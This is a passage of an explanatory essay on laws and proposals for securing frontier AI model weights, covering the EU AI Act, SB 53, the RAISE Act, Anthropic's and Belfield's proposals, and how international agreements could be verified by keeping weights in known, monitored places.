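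### What the law requires

Governments have started to turn these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the riskiest general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice and giving its safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

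The code is more specific than the Act. Signatories have to say which attackers they intend to stop, and they have five days to report a serious breach such as the theft of weights. The code exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can download a more capable one, which is reasonable because protecting the weaker model would delay hardly anybody.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, but the state doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A company could discover that a spy agency had copied its best model and have no duty under that clause to tell the state.

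New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Anthropic lists it with the California and EU rules as a law that requires developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that companies would have 72 hours to report safety incidents.

| Law | What it asks for | Who enforces it | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
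| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework | The state's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

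The American fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. An EU fine on a company with a turnover of €10 billion could reach €300 million, which might be more than the skipped security measures would have cost.

California's approach also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be liable for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A prosecutor can check whether a company kept a promise to require two approvals for every access to its weights, but has nothing specific to check if the company promised only "appropriate" controls. A legal minimum would remove some of the advantage of being vague.

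Publishing a framework still has some value, because customers, investors and researchers can compare such documents even if no regulator does. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a document in May to explain how its practices match the California and EU rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on managing security risks.

### Proposals for stricter rules

In the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic wants governments to require a security programme that covers the weights, the machines that train and run the model, and trusted partners' access. Developers would describe the programme publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would also hire people to attack their systems, including as insiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness turned up and whether they had fixed them.

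The proposal would close California's gap on theft by requiring developers to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, whether or not it had hurt anyone. They would have 15 days from discovering the copying or having good reason to believe it had happened. That is still a long time if the thief plans to publish the weights. A short private warning within a day or two, followed by a full report, would give defenders more time to prepare.

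Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also suggests ways to block unsafe models, such as barring a developer from releasing new ones until it corrects its violations. But Anthropic does not name a security level, so one regulator could interpret a programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise" as SL3 and another as SL4.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how requirements could tighten over time. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights, and the government would later codify stricter standards, perhaps based on RAND's levels. It could enforce them by letting only compliant companies buy large numbers of advanced chips.

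RAND's 2026 standard for SL3 would make the first step easier, because an inspector can check 262 controls more consistently than they can judge whether security is "adequate". But a company may work through the list without looking for weaknesses it leaves out. Regulators could reduce that risk by combining the list with test attacks.

Companies also need help that only governments can provide. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit a particular engineer or has found a flaw in a particular network device. Without a way to receive such warnings, the company has to defend against every possible threat. Brundage adds that governments could offer tax credits to chip companies that improve confidential computing, and favour products that use it when buying AI systems.

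Vetting is more difficult. Like Thiergart, Brundage thinks American AI companies rely on too many foreign citizens to require security clearances for everyone. Requiring them only for the few people who can copy the weights would be more practical, particularly if everyone else works through an interface. Even then, a company might have to move good engineers out of those roles because of their nationality.

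### Why international agreements depend on secure weights

If governments one day agree to limit what companies and states do with powerful models, each would need a way to check that the others comply. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries like the United States and China could verify such an agreement.

Suppose two countries agree not to use a certain model for cyberattacks, and each runs it in three declared data centres. Inspectors could install software in those centres to check every request. But if someone has moved a copy of the model to a fourth building, the inspectors will miss any attacks run from there. A model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro can run on one server, so the fourth building could be an ordinary office.

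Scher and Thiergart conclude that the most promising solution is to keep the weights in a few known places and monitor those places closely. The security must stop both outside thieves and the country that hosts the data centre, because that country may want a secret copy. It must therefore be stricter than a company's usual protection, which assumes that the company and its government are on the same side. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one to five years to develop and would probably require countries to cooperate on security.

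They also consider three ways to monitor a model without keeping the whole file in one place. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Alternatively, a central data centre could perform a small, essential part of every calculation, so that nobody could run the model without the centre's operator knowing. This would fail if someone reproduced that part. A third approach, restricting nearly all the world's AI chips, would be much harder to arrange.

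Scher and Thiergart propose connecting small groups of chips so that they can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips could still answer requests in text, but they could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. The same limit on data transfer would also slow anyone trying to copy the weights.

Some parts of an agreement don't depend on secure weights. Inspectors can count chips. They can also interview staff and protect whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart think countries could start doing within a year. These methods could reveal a secret training project even if nobody knew where its weights were. But they reveal much less about how people use an existing model, and no agreement could monitor every use of a model whose weights are public.

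An agreement could in turn lower the level of security that companies need. In its recommendations, Anthropic says that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. They would still have to keep out anyone who had not joined. But countries need strong security before they can verify an agreement, and they may not trust one another enough to build that security together until they have an agreement. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start the technical work before they need it.

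### Objections to state involvement

A government that collects information about companies' security becomes a target itself. Brundage mentions that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US Office of Personnel Management. Detailed descriptions of every frontier developer's defences would be even more useful to a thief looking for a way in. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reading the documents at the company and taking away only their conclusions.

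Officials might also abuse their power. They could use a security inspection to punish a company that had criticised the government or refused a military contract. Anthropic suggests several protections, such as requiring the agency to go to court for any penalty and to treat equally capable models alike. Another of its options would let the agency act only on a fixed list of violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. That would prevent some abuses, but it could also stop officials from acting on secret evidence of a danger that the company and its evaluator had missed.

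Strict rules may favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. Anthropic would apply its proposals only to developers that use a lot of computing power for training and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. This would spare small companies the expense, but it would also exempt any small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic is itself a large company, so its view of which rules are affordable is not neutral.

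Belfield's most ambitious proposal is for the United States, its allies and private companies to train frontier models together in heavily secured facilities. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or a single country. But the members would control both the best models and the chips needed to compete with them, so countries outside the group would have little reason to accept the project as a neutral safety measure.

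Most of these objections apply less to a government that sets a minimum security level and sends testers than to one that runs the data centres. A regulator can check that a company meets SL3 without holding a copy of any model or choosing who works at the company. Keeping the government out of a company's operations is harder at higher levels. If RAND is right that SL5 will require help from national security agencies, a company that wants the strongest protection against foreign states will have to rely on its own government.
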